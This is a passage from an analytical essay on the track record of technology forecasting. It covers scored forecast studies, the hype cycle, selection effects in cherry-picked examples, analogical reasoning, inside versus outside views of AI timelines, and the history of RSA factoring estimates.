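In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, the American defence analysts Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) gathered forecasts from many kinds of publication, rather than a single book, and checked whether and when each predicted event had happened. They examined nine features, including the field, the country and the type of publication. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than forecasts from opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

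The original sample had 310 checked forecasts. For a larger follow-up in 2012, the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The main weakness is that they could include only forecasts specific enough to check. This excludes vague claims, such as that robots will become more important, although much hype takes that form.

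Muehlhauser, who then worked at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a further study limited to forecasts of ten years or more. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000*. She counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years.

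A 1972 forecast in her set shows how generous this rule can be. It put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure that year was about 370, and it reached 380 in about 2005. Because the forecast was made 28 years ahead, the rule allows an error of more than eight years, so 2005 is close enough.

Even so, only 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. For technology alone it was 47 out of 128. Mullins's counts differed between fields:

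| Field | Forecasts checked | Successful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

Economic forecasts did clearly worse than the rest, but more than half of them came from scenario exercises, which also did rather badly in other fields. Like Albright, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than those about other technologies. They found the same for robots and autonomous machines, but could not explain this from their data.

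Among the wrong forecasts in Mullins's sample, about twice as many had not come true at all as had come true at the wrong time. Her tables imply that 152 of 423 forecasts came true on time, 84 came true outside the window and 187 had not come true. These counts exclude twelve forecasts she set aside, whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years.

She also concluded that every forecasting method did better than random guessing, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. But in her data, forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time. She had tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and treated a failure to show that it was worse as evidence that it was better. The 21% estimate is also doubtful, because it assumes that events fall at random within a 59-year period. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, did not find this baseline convincing.

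### Experts, trends and horizons

In Mullins's set, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts ever came true, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts based on quantitative trends. This contradicts part of the earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

But nearly all her expert forecasts come from one document, a 1964 report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. It collected the answers of several expert panels to questions about the distant future. The comparison is therefore largely between that report and three others that used trends. One of the three, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, had the best record of any document with more than a few forecasts, with 19 out of 28 correct. NASA also had an advantage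 over most forecasters because it could build some of the things it predicted. For example, one 1975 forecast in the set was about the data rate of a satellite relay system that NASA later put into orbit.

The two studies also appear to disagree about time horizons. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. Mullins found almost no difference, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty years and 36% beyond that. One reason is that she had no short-range forecasts for comparison. She also allowed more error in longer forecasts, counting a ten-year forecast as a success if it was off by no more than three years, but a thirty-year forecast if it was off by no more than nine. Similar success rates therefore mean that the longer forecasts were less precise.

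### Too early or too late

Both studies found that predicted events were about as likely to arrive before the forecast date as after it, although people often assume that forecasters promise things too soon. When the RAND experts' predictions came true, they did so on average six years earlier than the panels had expected.

This balance in timing holds only for technologies that arrived, because nobody can calculate a timing error for an event that has not happened. Mullins therefore had to leave out the 187 forecasts that didn't come true. Where one of these promised a new technology by a certain year, the forecaster was too early, but we don't know by how much. Some of the 187 were about things like population or economic growth, for which "too early" makes little sense, so they can't all be counted as premature promises.

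The RAND experts' average six-year bias toward late dates may also be partly due to the wording of their forecasts. They predicted that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. When the subject of a forecast seemed to exist already, Mullins's researchers assumed that they were misunderstanding the forecast. If some of those forecasts were included in the average, they would make the experts look too cautious.

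The RAND panels seem to have made both of the mistakes people accuse experts of. They expected many things that never came and were slow to expect some that did.

### More generous scorers

Other assessments have been more favorable. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, assessed several authors' 1990s predictions about the military technology of 2020 and judged their accuracy "respectably high". Forecasts about collecting and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other physical equipment, which fits the pattern Albright found for civilian technology.

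Both men worked for the US Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range planning is worthwhile, and they scored the forecasts two years before the target date. They warn that scores are hard to compare when groups use different methods. "Respectably high" on their scale and 35% on Mullins's could therefore describe equally good forecasters.

Arb Research, a small consultancy, scored predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had asked for the work, and his article *The track record of futurists seems fine* gives his conclusion. He wanted people who had thought seriously about future technology and were not famous just for having guessed right. Clarke may not fully meet the second condition, because he owes some of his reputation to a 1945 article proposing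 communications satellites.

Asimov's best-known forecasts show how much a prediction's score depends on who is judging it. In a 1964 newspaper article about life in 2014, he correctly predicted that people would see as well as hear the person they telephoned, and wrongly predicted that vehicles would travel on jets of compressed air. He also wrote that robots would exist but would be neither common nor very good. A generous judge would call the robot prediction remarkably sober, while a strict one would question whether anything could have proved it false.

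Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, thinks that Karnofsky and Arb were too lenient and that the record of futurists is quite bad. He gives the inventor Ray Kurzweil an accuracy of 7%. Kurzweil had claimed 86% when he graded his own predictions for 2009. They did not grade identical lists, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The summary *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* credits the economist Bryan Caplan with 100%. Caplan achieved this by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones.

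Kurzweil's score also complicates the good results for quantitative methods, since he is famous for extending trends. He was right that computers would keep getting faster, but many of his predictions were that people would be using particular products by a given year, and the trend in computer speed is little help in predicting that.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that past exercises had taught him little about how far ahead people can usefully forecast. His first complaint is vague wording. A 1964 forecast predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Another predicted a central data store with "wide access" by 1991. If that means thousands of users, the early internet qualifies, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early.

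Mullins had the same problem with flying cars. Under her rules, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because people had built some, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Many promoters leave it unclear which they are promising, so they can choose the easier one afterwards.

Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers found two sources on the subject, but neither had a figure for that year. Another forecast was about Americans aged 14 and over, but one of the sources counted only those aged 15 and over. Mullins left more than three hundred assessable forecasts unchecked because her team ran out of time or could not find good enough information. Nobody knows whether those forecasts were more or less accurate than the rest.

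Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, they did well if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly if they gave each one 90%. A high score may also only mean that the questions were easy. In 1990, for example, it was easy to predict that the world would still have more than five billion people in 2000.

Muehlhauser also doubts that many of these forecasters tried very hard to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies later checked the forecasts. Kahn became the leader of his profession because of a book whose forecasts nobody could score for 33 years.

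Even where one method did better, it is hard to say why, because no one assigned methods to forecasters at random. Forecasters who used trend lines may have done well because they were predicting things that already had trend lines. This is probably the most serious limit on the advice to prefer quantitative forecasts, since a technology that does not exist yet has no sales or performance figures to extend, although some of its parts may.

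The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his study of political experts. His questions had fixed sets of possible answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same, so he knew that a random guess would be right one time in three. But when he published the main results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. The forecasts also concerned politics and economics, so his method is easier to apply to technology than his results are.

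The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about robots, cars and space travel on 1 January 2018 and has scored them in public every January since. He predicted, for instance, that an ordinary American with enough money would not be able to buy a flying car before 2036. Many of his predictions have this "no earlier than" form, which favours a sceptic because they count as correct if nothing happens before the date. He also scores the predictions himself, but they are dated and readers can check his scoring.

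None of these scores counts what forecasters left out. In 1892, according to Communications of the ACM, the American Press Association asked 74 prominent people to describe the world a hundred years later. They expected people to travel mainly by railway and pneumatic tube, and thought trade would end war. None of them mentioned the computer. Someone scoring their predictions could mark the pneumatic tubes as wrong but would not count the omission of the computer as an error.

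### The hype cycle

According to the hype cycle, a popular theory that the American technology consultancy Gartner has published since 1995, expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Every year Gartner places current technologies on a curve showing these stages.

If most technologies followed the curve, the argument from past hype would be weaker, because disappointment would be a normal stage on the way to success. An investor could then buy in the trough and wait.

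Researchers who checked Gartner's hype cycle curve found little support for it as a general rule. Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer, in *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010), noted that the scientific literature had barely examined it in fifteen years of use. They also noted that the curve combines a burst of public excitement with the gradual improvement of the technology itself, and saw no obvious reason why the improvement should begin to show just as the excitement fades. In 2016, Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's own reports for the pattern and found that the reports did not consistently fit it. They suggested studying hype, disappointment and recovery without assuming that these come in a fixed sequence.

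The investor Michael Mullany counted more than 200 technologies on Gartner's main yearly charts up to 2016. Over fifty appeared for only one year. He found only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, that had moved along the curve roughly as Gartner describes. In 2024, *The Economist* traced technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth go through the whole sequence from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Many of the others became common without any crash. It estimated that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered.

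These figures are rough because Gartner renames and merges its categories and does not publish a measurement of "expectations" that others could check. Still, by *The Economist*'s estimate, a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover. Gartner's charts have a symbol for technologies that will be "obsolete before plateau", but the curve has no branch for them, so every technology on the chart appears to be on its way to the plateau.

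## How much can a few chosen examples prove?

Aird had another objection to the stories about Rutherford, Fermi and the Wrights, which would hold even if every detail in them were true. Ord and Yudkowsky wanted to show that experts can be badly wrong, and they chose cases in which experts were. Aird could only guess how they found these cases. They might have searched for failures, remembered some from earlier searches, or known of many forecasts and mentioned only the ones that fitted. Any of these methods would have produced examples of failure, however reliable experts usually are.

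In a footnote to *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird says the evidence is that people looking for clear mistakes found four. He thinks they would be almost as likely to find four if experts were right about technology 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

### Four failures out of a thousand

An archive of 1,000 statements in which experts dismissed a technology would contain 10 wrong dismissals if the experts were wrong 1% of the time, and 300 if they were wrong 30% of the time. An author who needs four wrong dismissals for a chapter would find them in either case, though the search would take longer if there were only 10.

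Statisticians compare two hypotheses with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. The evidence here is that a determined author found four failures. This was almost certain to happen under either hypothesis, so the ratio is close to 1, and the chapter gives readers almost no reason to prefer 30% to 1%.

Suppose instead that the author draws four statements at random, returning each to the archive before drawing the next, and all four prove wrong. If 1% of the dismissals were wrong, the probability of this would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If 30% were wrong, it would be 0.3⁴, or about one in 123. The likelihood ratio is therefore 30⁴, or 810,000 to 1 in favour of the 30% hypothesis. A reader who had thought 1% a thousand times more probable than 30% should now think 30% about 810 times more probable than 1%, even if these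 are the same four statements that the first author quoted.

The main problem is how the cases were chosen, rather than how few there are. A commenter defended small samples with an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. Someone who has no idea what a jelly baby weighs will learn a lot from weighing one, if they pick it from the packet at random. Aird agreed, and edited his post to make clear that the selection of cases was his main concern.

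The length of the search would also help show how common failures are. An author who reads the archive in random order will need to read about 13 statements to find four failures if 30% are wrong, and about 400 if 1% are wrong. Writers of popular books rarely mention how many correct dismissals they read along the way. Aird noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all drew on the same few cases. He thought they had probably influenced each other, but suggested that the overlap might also be a weak sign that clear failures are hard to find. He had not searched for others himself.

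The four cases should still change the mind of anyone who thinks experts are almost never wrong about technology. If only one dismissal in a thousand were wrong, the archive would contain only one failure, and the author could not have found four. Aird accepts that many people start with something like this belief, and he thinks Ord and Yudkowsky are right to challenge it.

### A short list of important inventions

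Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied to Aird that even hand-picked cases can be useful if they come from a small enough set. Suppose history has had only about 100 very important technologies, including nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. If those two surprised almost the whole world, then at least 2% of the set did, even if none of the others did. Kokotajlo thought the two might belong in the top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10% for that smaller group.

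The same reasoning applies to the archive, but four failures out of 1,000 give a minimum of only 0.4%, which hardly anyone would dispute. Kokotajlo's minimum is higher because his list is short. His minimum also suits Ord's purpose, since Ord was writing about threats to human survival, where even a 2% chance of being caught unprepared is serious. Aird accepted the point and added that Ord and Yudkowsky care mostly about the most important technologies, although they sometimes seem to make claims about technology in general.

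Kokotajlo admitted that he had no principled way to decide which technologies are important. People may remember the aeroplane and the bomb as important partly because they were so startling, and if so, the selection effect has already shaped the list of 100.

The bomb was also an unusual surprise because governments went to great lengths to hide it from the public. Aird points out that most Manhattan Project workers did not know what the project was for, and that Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president. Hiroshima is therefore better evidence about technologies that governments develop in secret during a war than about those whose developers publish their results.

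The list also contains only technologies that arrived. We can use it to estimate the chance that an important technology will come as a surprise if it comes at all, but not the chance that a technology experts have dismissed will arrive. The second chance depends on how many dismissed ideas never came to anything.

Kokotajlo also suggested a fairer sample. He had worked on a project at AI Impacts, a research group, that collected technologies whose performance jumped far above the earlier trend. Researchers could look up how much each jump surprised people. The sample would be fairer because nobody chose the cases for their embarrassing quotations, though it would not be perfect, since such jumps are probably more surprising than ordinary progress.

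Lists of failed promises have the same flaw as lists of failed dismissals. An archive of 1,000 promises would contain 200 failures if 20% failed and 800 if 80% failed, and an author looking for Concorde, the Aerocar and electricity too cheap to meter would find them in either. Four random promises that had all failed would favour the 80% hypothesis by 256 to 1, but these examples were not chosen at random. Kokotajlo's argument is little help here, because promoters have made far too many promises for a handful of failures to set a useful minimum. Muehlhauser noticed the same habit in the debate about long-range forecasting, where people who think it possible list forecasts that came true and people who think it impossible list forecasts that failed. The scored sets of forecasts are better evidence because the forecasters wrote them down before anyone knew the results.

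### When one case can be enough

You need many cases to learn how often experts are wrong, but you may need only one if you think two things work in the same way. For example, if a log held your weight across a stream yesterday, a similar log will probably hold it today. Philosophers have tried to explain what makes some of these inferences good and others worthless.

Counting similarities is not enough to judge an analogy, because many of them are irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) attributes to John Stuart Mill the view that every resemblance makes the conclusion somewhat more probable unless we know it to be irrelevant. But the philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "is the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", said of lines. This resemblance gives us no reason to expect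 lines of the same length to gather in groups, as swans of the same colour often do.

The British philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). She set out comparisons in a table with a column for each case. Each row pairs a feature of the earlier case with its counterpart in the target, and the relations within a column connect the features of a single case. Hesse required these relations to be causal, so the properties the two cases share must help cause the property we want to predict in the target.

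Hesse also rejected a comparison if the target turned out to lack something essential to the earlier case. Physicists once made good progress by treating heat as a fluid. A fluid is conserved as it flows, but they later found that heat is not, because it can turn into work. By her test, that discovery ruled out the comparison.

Hesse's causal requirement excludes some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed metal rods attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too, and he asked for an experiment to settle the question. He was right, although he knew of no causal connection between the twelve shared properties and the attraction to pointed rods.

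The philosopher Paul Bartha allows for connections other than causes. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), he asks people first to state exactly how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the earlier case, which he calls the "prior association". They should then ask whether the same connection could hold in the target, and especially whether the target lacks anything the connection depends on.

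One of the encyclopedia's examples is from geometry. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the suggestion by Bartha's method, a mathematician would take a proof of the result about rectangles and check whether any of its ideas are known to fail in three dimensions, rather than count the ways boxes resemble rectangles.

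John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general test will work. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he complains that even Bartha's detailed version leaves people to weigh the competing considerations by intuition. In his view, a comparison is only as good as the particular facts that connect the two cases. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, which grew until they joined the bright part. He compared them to mountain peaks on Earth, which catch the sun before the plains below. Norton argues that Galileo didn't need the Earth for this comparison, because light also reaches the tip of the nose first when a face turns towards a lantern. Galileo's argument depended on the fact that the dark patches on the moon were shadows, cast by sunlight travelling in straight lines. He could then use geometry to calculate that the highest mountains rose about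 four miles.

Norton's best example for a forecaster comes from nuclear physics. In 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the splitting of uranium by comparing the nucleus to a drop of liquid, which a slight tap can break in two. In a later textbook, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences between nuclei and drops. They calculated what the comparison implied and checked it against measurements, rather than trying to decide which list was longer or weightier. The comparison was poor at predicting the energy levels of a nucleus, but good at predicting when a nucleus would be unstable enough to split.

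According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norton's approach works well when we already know the fact that covers both cases, as Galileo knew how shadows behave, but gives little guidance when we don't. Forecasters usually don't know such a fact. Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that analogy has no universal formal logic. Forecasters can accept this and still find Bartha's questions useful for deciding what to investigate.

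### From flight to thinking machines

People have often argued that because birds fly and people eventually built aeroplanes, people will also eventually build thinking computers modelled on the brain. The comparison is better evidence that such computers are possible than evidence of when they will arrive.

In both flight and artificial intelligence, nature already does what the engineers want to do. By Hesse's test, this shared feature is closely connected to whether the technology is possible. Birds are heavier than air and obey the same laws of physics as machines, so those laws must allow heavy objects to fly. In the same way, the brain shows that the laws of physics allow a physical object to think. But the shared feature has no connection to when the technology will be invented. Birds had been flying throughout human history, so their existence cannot explain why people first made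 powered flights in 1903 rather than 1603.

Bartha's method begins with what made powered flight possible. By 1903 petrol engines had become light enough for their power, the Wrights had learned to control a glider, and they had tested small wings in a wind tunnel to find out how larger ones would behave. Someone who wants to use flight to predict when a thinking machine will be built has to find counterparts for these, in particular a measurement on a small machine that would predict the performance of a much larger one. If nobody knows of such a measurement, the comparison can't be used to predict a date.

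The two cases may also differ in an important way, which is whether people can explain their goal without pointing to the natural example. In *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky asks people who want to imitate the brain to explain, without mentioning a human being, what intelligence is and why their machine should have it. He expects them to have no answer. He then imagines telling the Wright brothers that he has never seen a bird and asking what they mean by flying. They can answer that a heavy object will rise off the ground and move through the air unsupported, because its wings push air downwards.

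Norton would leave out the comparison with birds. Aeroplanes fly because air pushes up on a suitably shaped surface moving through it, as it does on a bird's wing or a hand held out of a car window. The corresponding fact about brains and computers might be that thinking is a kind of calculation, which any sufficiently powerful machine could carry out. That may well be true, but we would have to find out by studying brains and computers, because the history of aviation has no bearing on it.

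People also draw a more practical lesson from flight, that engineers don't need to copy nature closely. Aeroplanes have wings but don't flap them. It was hard to know in advance that the wings mattered and the flapping didn't, and many early inventors built machines that flapped. Flight shows that partial imitation can succeed, but it doesn't show which features of the brain engineers would need to copy and which they could leave out.

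### Inside and outside views

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is much more willing than Yudkowsky to predict new technologies from old ones. They have argued about it since at least 2005. Both use a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo drew in 1993. Someone taking an inside view predicts from the details of the case, such as the plan and the obstacles to completing it, while someone taking an outside view predicts from the statistics of similar cases. For example, a builder might promise a kitchen in six weeks based on the plan, while a neighbour taking the outside view would check how long the last twenty kitchens took.

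The outside view has done well for everyday tasks. In a 2002 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found that planning their Christmas shopping in detail made people expect to finish earlier, but did not make them finish earlier. One group described in detail when, where and how they would shop, and on average expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, who only had to say when they would finish, expected to be done four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas.

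Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the same method can work for something that has never happened before. In an email quoted in Hanson's *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky argued that an outside view requires past cases almost as alike as repeated draws from the same urn, so there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson replied that one could collect predictions of events that people had called unprecedented, and count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky answered in the same thread that if the reference class isn't obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

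In *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008), Hanson used a reference class of his own to predict a "singularity", by which he meant a sudden change to much faster growth. He counted perhaps four in the past: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Growth was steady between these changes, and each came with little warning. He thought the next one would probably resemble them.

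Yudkowsky criticised this kind of reasoning the same month in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*. A computer chip adds numbers because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would do it, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. It would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. He accepted that people can predict from resemblance when the cases all come from the same underlying process, such as Christmas shopping from one year to the next. He thought it unreliable when the cases are less alike, especially if the forecaster has a motive for choosing one reference class over another.

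Hanson objected to the word "surface". In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he explained that whether a feature is superficial depends on the question. A hammer's colour and texture are irrelevant to the cost of carrying it around, which depends on its volume and mass, but they matter if you want to hang it on a wall as decoration. He believed that economists' studies of innovation and growth had identified the features that matter for predicting machine minds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post warned that the inside view invites bias, since anyone can dismiss an outside view by calling it a surface similarity.

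Yudkowsky later named this problem "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he gives the example of a blogger who classed belief in a coming singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world. The blogger claimed that none of those beliefs had ever come true, which makes a singularity look very unlikely. Hanson instead classed a singularity with big changes in growth, which have happened several times. Both took an outside view of the same event, but they reached opposite conclusions because they chose different classes. Hanson replied in a comment on the post that he had never offered his projection as the last word, and that inside and outside views are the ends of a continuum.

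Yudkowsky has the better argument about choosing a class. When a technology could belong to a dozen classes with very different success rates, the forecast depends mostly on which class the forecaster chooses. It would help to choose several classes before looking up how their members turned out, and then to report all the results. If the success rates range from 0% to 100%, the forecaster learns that the method can't answer the question.

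Yudkowsky's own alternative has a weakness too, because it requires knowing which features are deep. He wrote in 2008 that building a computer as a neural network and expecting it to think was no better than building one in the shape of a little person. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. One reader later commented that this passage "has aged poorly", which is hard to deny now that the leading AI systems are neural networks. Yudkowsky was still right that resembling a brain doesn't make a machine intelligent, but people who tried neural networks because brains are made of neurons made a better guess than he allowed. Several commenters on *Failure by Analogy* had defended analogy as a source of guesses that people then have to test.

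By 2021 the phrase "outside view" had become so popular that Kokotajlo wanted people to stop using it. When people told him that something seemed unlikely "on the outside view", he would ask what they meant. Some had a reference class and data, but others only meant that the idea sounded weird. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommends saying "reference class forecasting", "trend extrapolation", "deference" or "anti-weirdness heuristic" instead. This would prevent people from using evidence for one method to support another. The shopping study, for example, supports checking how long similar tasks took, but not the rule that strange ideas are false.

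### Asking for every comparison

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tried to make comparisons more accurate by changing how experts use them. In *Structured analogies in forecasting*, Green describes a procedure in which experts list as many analogies to the target as they can think of and rate how similar each one is. They then match each analogy's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the target. An administrator, rather than the experts, works out the forecast from these answers.

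Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested the method on eight conflicts, asking experts to predict what the parties would decide. Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the one they considered closest. Working together did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

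Those 60% may simply have known more about conflicts. However, Green's *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a separate comparison on eight real conflicts, found that experts using unaided judgement did little better than novices, and that more experience did not make them more accurate. This suggests that experience helps mainly when people use it in an organised way. But one count of this research includes only 60 forecasts by experts working alone with structured analogies and 96 by experts working alone without them, so part of the improvement could be luck.

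Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* lists structured analogies as one of only two openly documented methods that had predicted conflicts better than guessing. The magazine belongs to the business school where Armstrong taught. In this research, analogies did less well than role-playing, in which students acted out the parties' roles and produced the right decision 62% of the time.

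The experiment was about conflicts, so the 46% figure doesn't show how well the method would predict a new technology. Many disputes resemble earlier ones, and Green and Armstrong could give their experts a short list of possible decisions to choose from. But an invention can arrive in any year or never, and the forecaster may have no close precedent.

The procedure could still improve arguments about technology, because experts have to list every comparison they can think of, not just their favourite. Aaronson would have to consider fusion power, and the reader who raised fusion against him would have to consider the Manhattan Project. Both would know how those projects had turned out, so the procedure would not completely remove the selection effect. Experts with the right experience would also be hard to find, because few engineers have worked on even two inventions as important as the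 aeroplane, whereas a labour negotiator may have been through dozens of strikes.

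## What does the history of code-breaking show about forecasts?

Forecasts about code-breaking are usually specific enough to score, while many other old forecasts about technology are too vague. Cryptographers, who design and attack codes, publish estimates of how long a particular code will last, and anyone can check whether someone has broken it. For example, anyone can check a claim to have factored a large number by multiplying the factors together. The test cases can also be chosen more fairly. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, RSA Security published a list of numbers in 1991 and offered prizes for factoring them, so nobody could pick the test cases after seeing which numbers had been factored.

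### Forty quadrillion years

The most famous failed forecast in cryptography predates that list. In August 1977 Martin Gardner introduced RSA to the public in his Scientific American column. Its inventors, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, gave him a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, RSA-129, and offered $100 to the first person to decrypt it. In a letter to Gardner, Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years, about three million times the age of the universe. He assumed a computer that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and find the remainder in a billionth of a second.

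A team factored RSA-129 in April 1994 and decrypted the message, "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage". In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, Atkins, Graff and colleagues tried to work out where Rivest's figure had come from. The fastest method with a published analysis in 1977 would have taken about four quadrillion years, a tenth of his figure, so they suspect he miscounted the zeros. Rivest couldn't remember how he had calculated it, but the lower figure would have made the code sound just as safe.

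### Methods, machines and volunteers

Arjen Lenstra, one of the team's leaders, said in an announcement posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1994) that the result would have been "unimaginable" in 1977. He credited advances in computing and the growth of the internet. Both were necessary, but neither explains why Rivest's estimate was so wrong. Rivest had assumed a computer nearly 100,000 times as fast as a good workstation of 1994, so he had greatly overestimated hardware speed.

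Rivest wrongly assumed that the methods would stay the same. On his imaginary computer, a method that Hendrik Lenstra discovered in about 1985 would probably have factored RSA-129 in two months. Atkins and colleagues calculate that this is 240 quadrillion times faster than Rivest's estimate, or 24 quadrillion times if he did miscount. The method they used, the quadratic sieve, might have taken less than a day on the same computer.

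The quadratic sieve looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number you want to factor. For example, when you divide by 1649, 41² leaves 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6400, which is 80². Multiplying 41 by 43 gives 1763, which leaves 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, and 1649 must divide the difference between them, which is (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, and 1649 is 17 × 97.

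The trick works because 32 and 200 have only small prime factors, which makes them easy to combine into a square. For RSA-129 the team needed more than eight million such results, which computers could search for separately. About 600 volunteers ran the program on some 1,600 machines, including a couple of fax machines, and emailed their results to the team. The search took less than 220 days, and a supercomputer then took 45 hours to find the right combinations.

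A machine executing a million instructions per second, roughly the speed of a good minicomputer in 1977, would have taken about 5,000 years to factor the number with the quadratic sieve. A 1994 workstation would have taken about 120 years, and the volunteers took seven months. Faster machines therefore sped up the work by a factor of about 40, pooling them by about 200, and better methods by at least ten quadrillion. These figures are rough because the sieve's speed depends heavily on the speed of a computer's memory. Atkins and colleagues call their own conversion between machines "energetic handwaving".

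Forecasts were much better when the method stayed the same. Factoring experts measure work in mips-years, where one mips-year is the work a computer does in a year at a million instructions per second. A 116-digit number had taken 400 mips-years to factor, and researchers predicted from this that a 120-digit number would take 950. It took 825. Extending that result to 129 digits gave a forecast of 4,200 mips-years, and the 129-digit number RSA-129 took between 4,000 and 6,000.

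Atkins and colleagues also considered 512-bit numbers, which have 155 digits and were then common in RSA keys. They expected that factoring one with the quadratic sieve would take at least 500,000 mips-years, but they made no firm prediction because a newer method, the number field sieve, might do much better. Five years later, another team used the number field sieve to factor a 155-digit number in about 8,000 mips-years.

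### Brent's line

In 1976 the mathematician Richard Guy wrote that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored 80-digit numbers of no special form before the end of the century. Richard Brent, a computer scientist then at Oxford, reported in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms* (2000) that factoring 100-digit numbers had become routine. He also plotted the largest number of no special form factored by each date from 1964 to 2000, and extended the trend.

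He had a reason to expect a particular curve. With the number field sieve, the work grows roughly exponentially with the cube root of the number of digits. If computers also become exponentially more powerful, the cube root of the record should rise in a straight line. Writing D for the number of digits and Y for the year, Brent's line was

D^(1/3) = (Y − 1928.6) / 13.24

For a 232-digit number, the cube root is about 6.14. Multiplying by 13.24 gives 81.4, and adding 1928.6 gives 2010. A team factored a number of that size on 12 December 2009. Brent had offered his extrapolation only "for what it is worth", and it was right to within weeks almost ten years later. The next records were far behind the line, as the dates in LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* and more recent reports show:

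| Digits | Year on Brent's line | When someone factored it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2006 | May 2005 |
| 232 | 2010 | December 2009 |
| 240 | 2011 | December 2019 |
| 250 | 2012 | February 2020 |
| 260 | 2013 | September 2026 |
| 309 | 2018 | Not yet |

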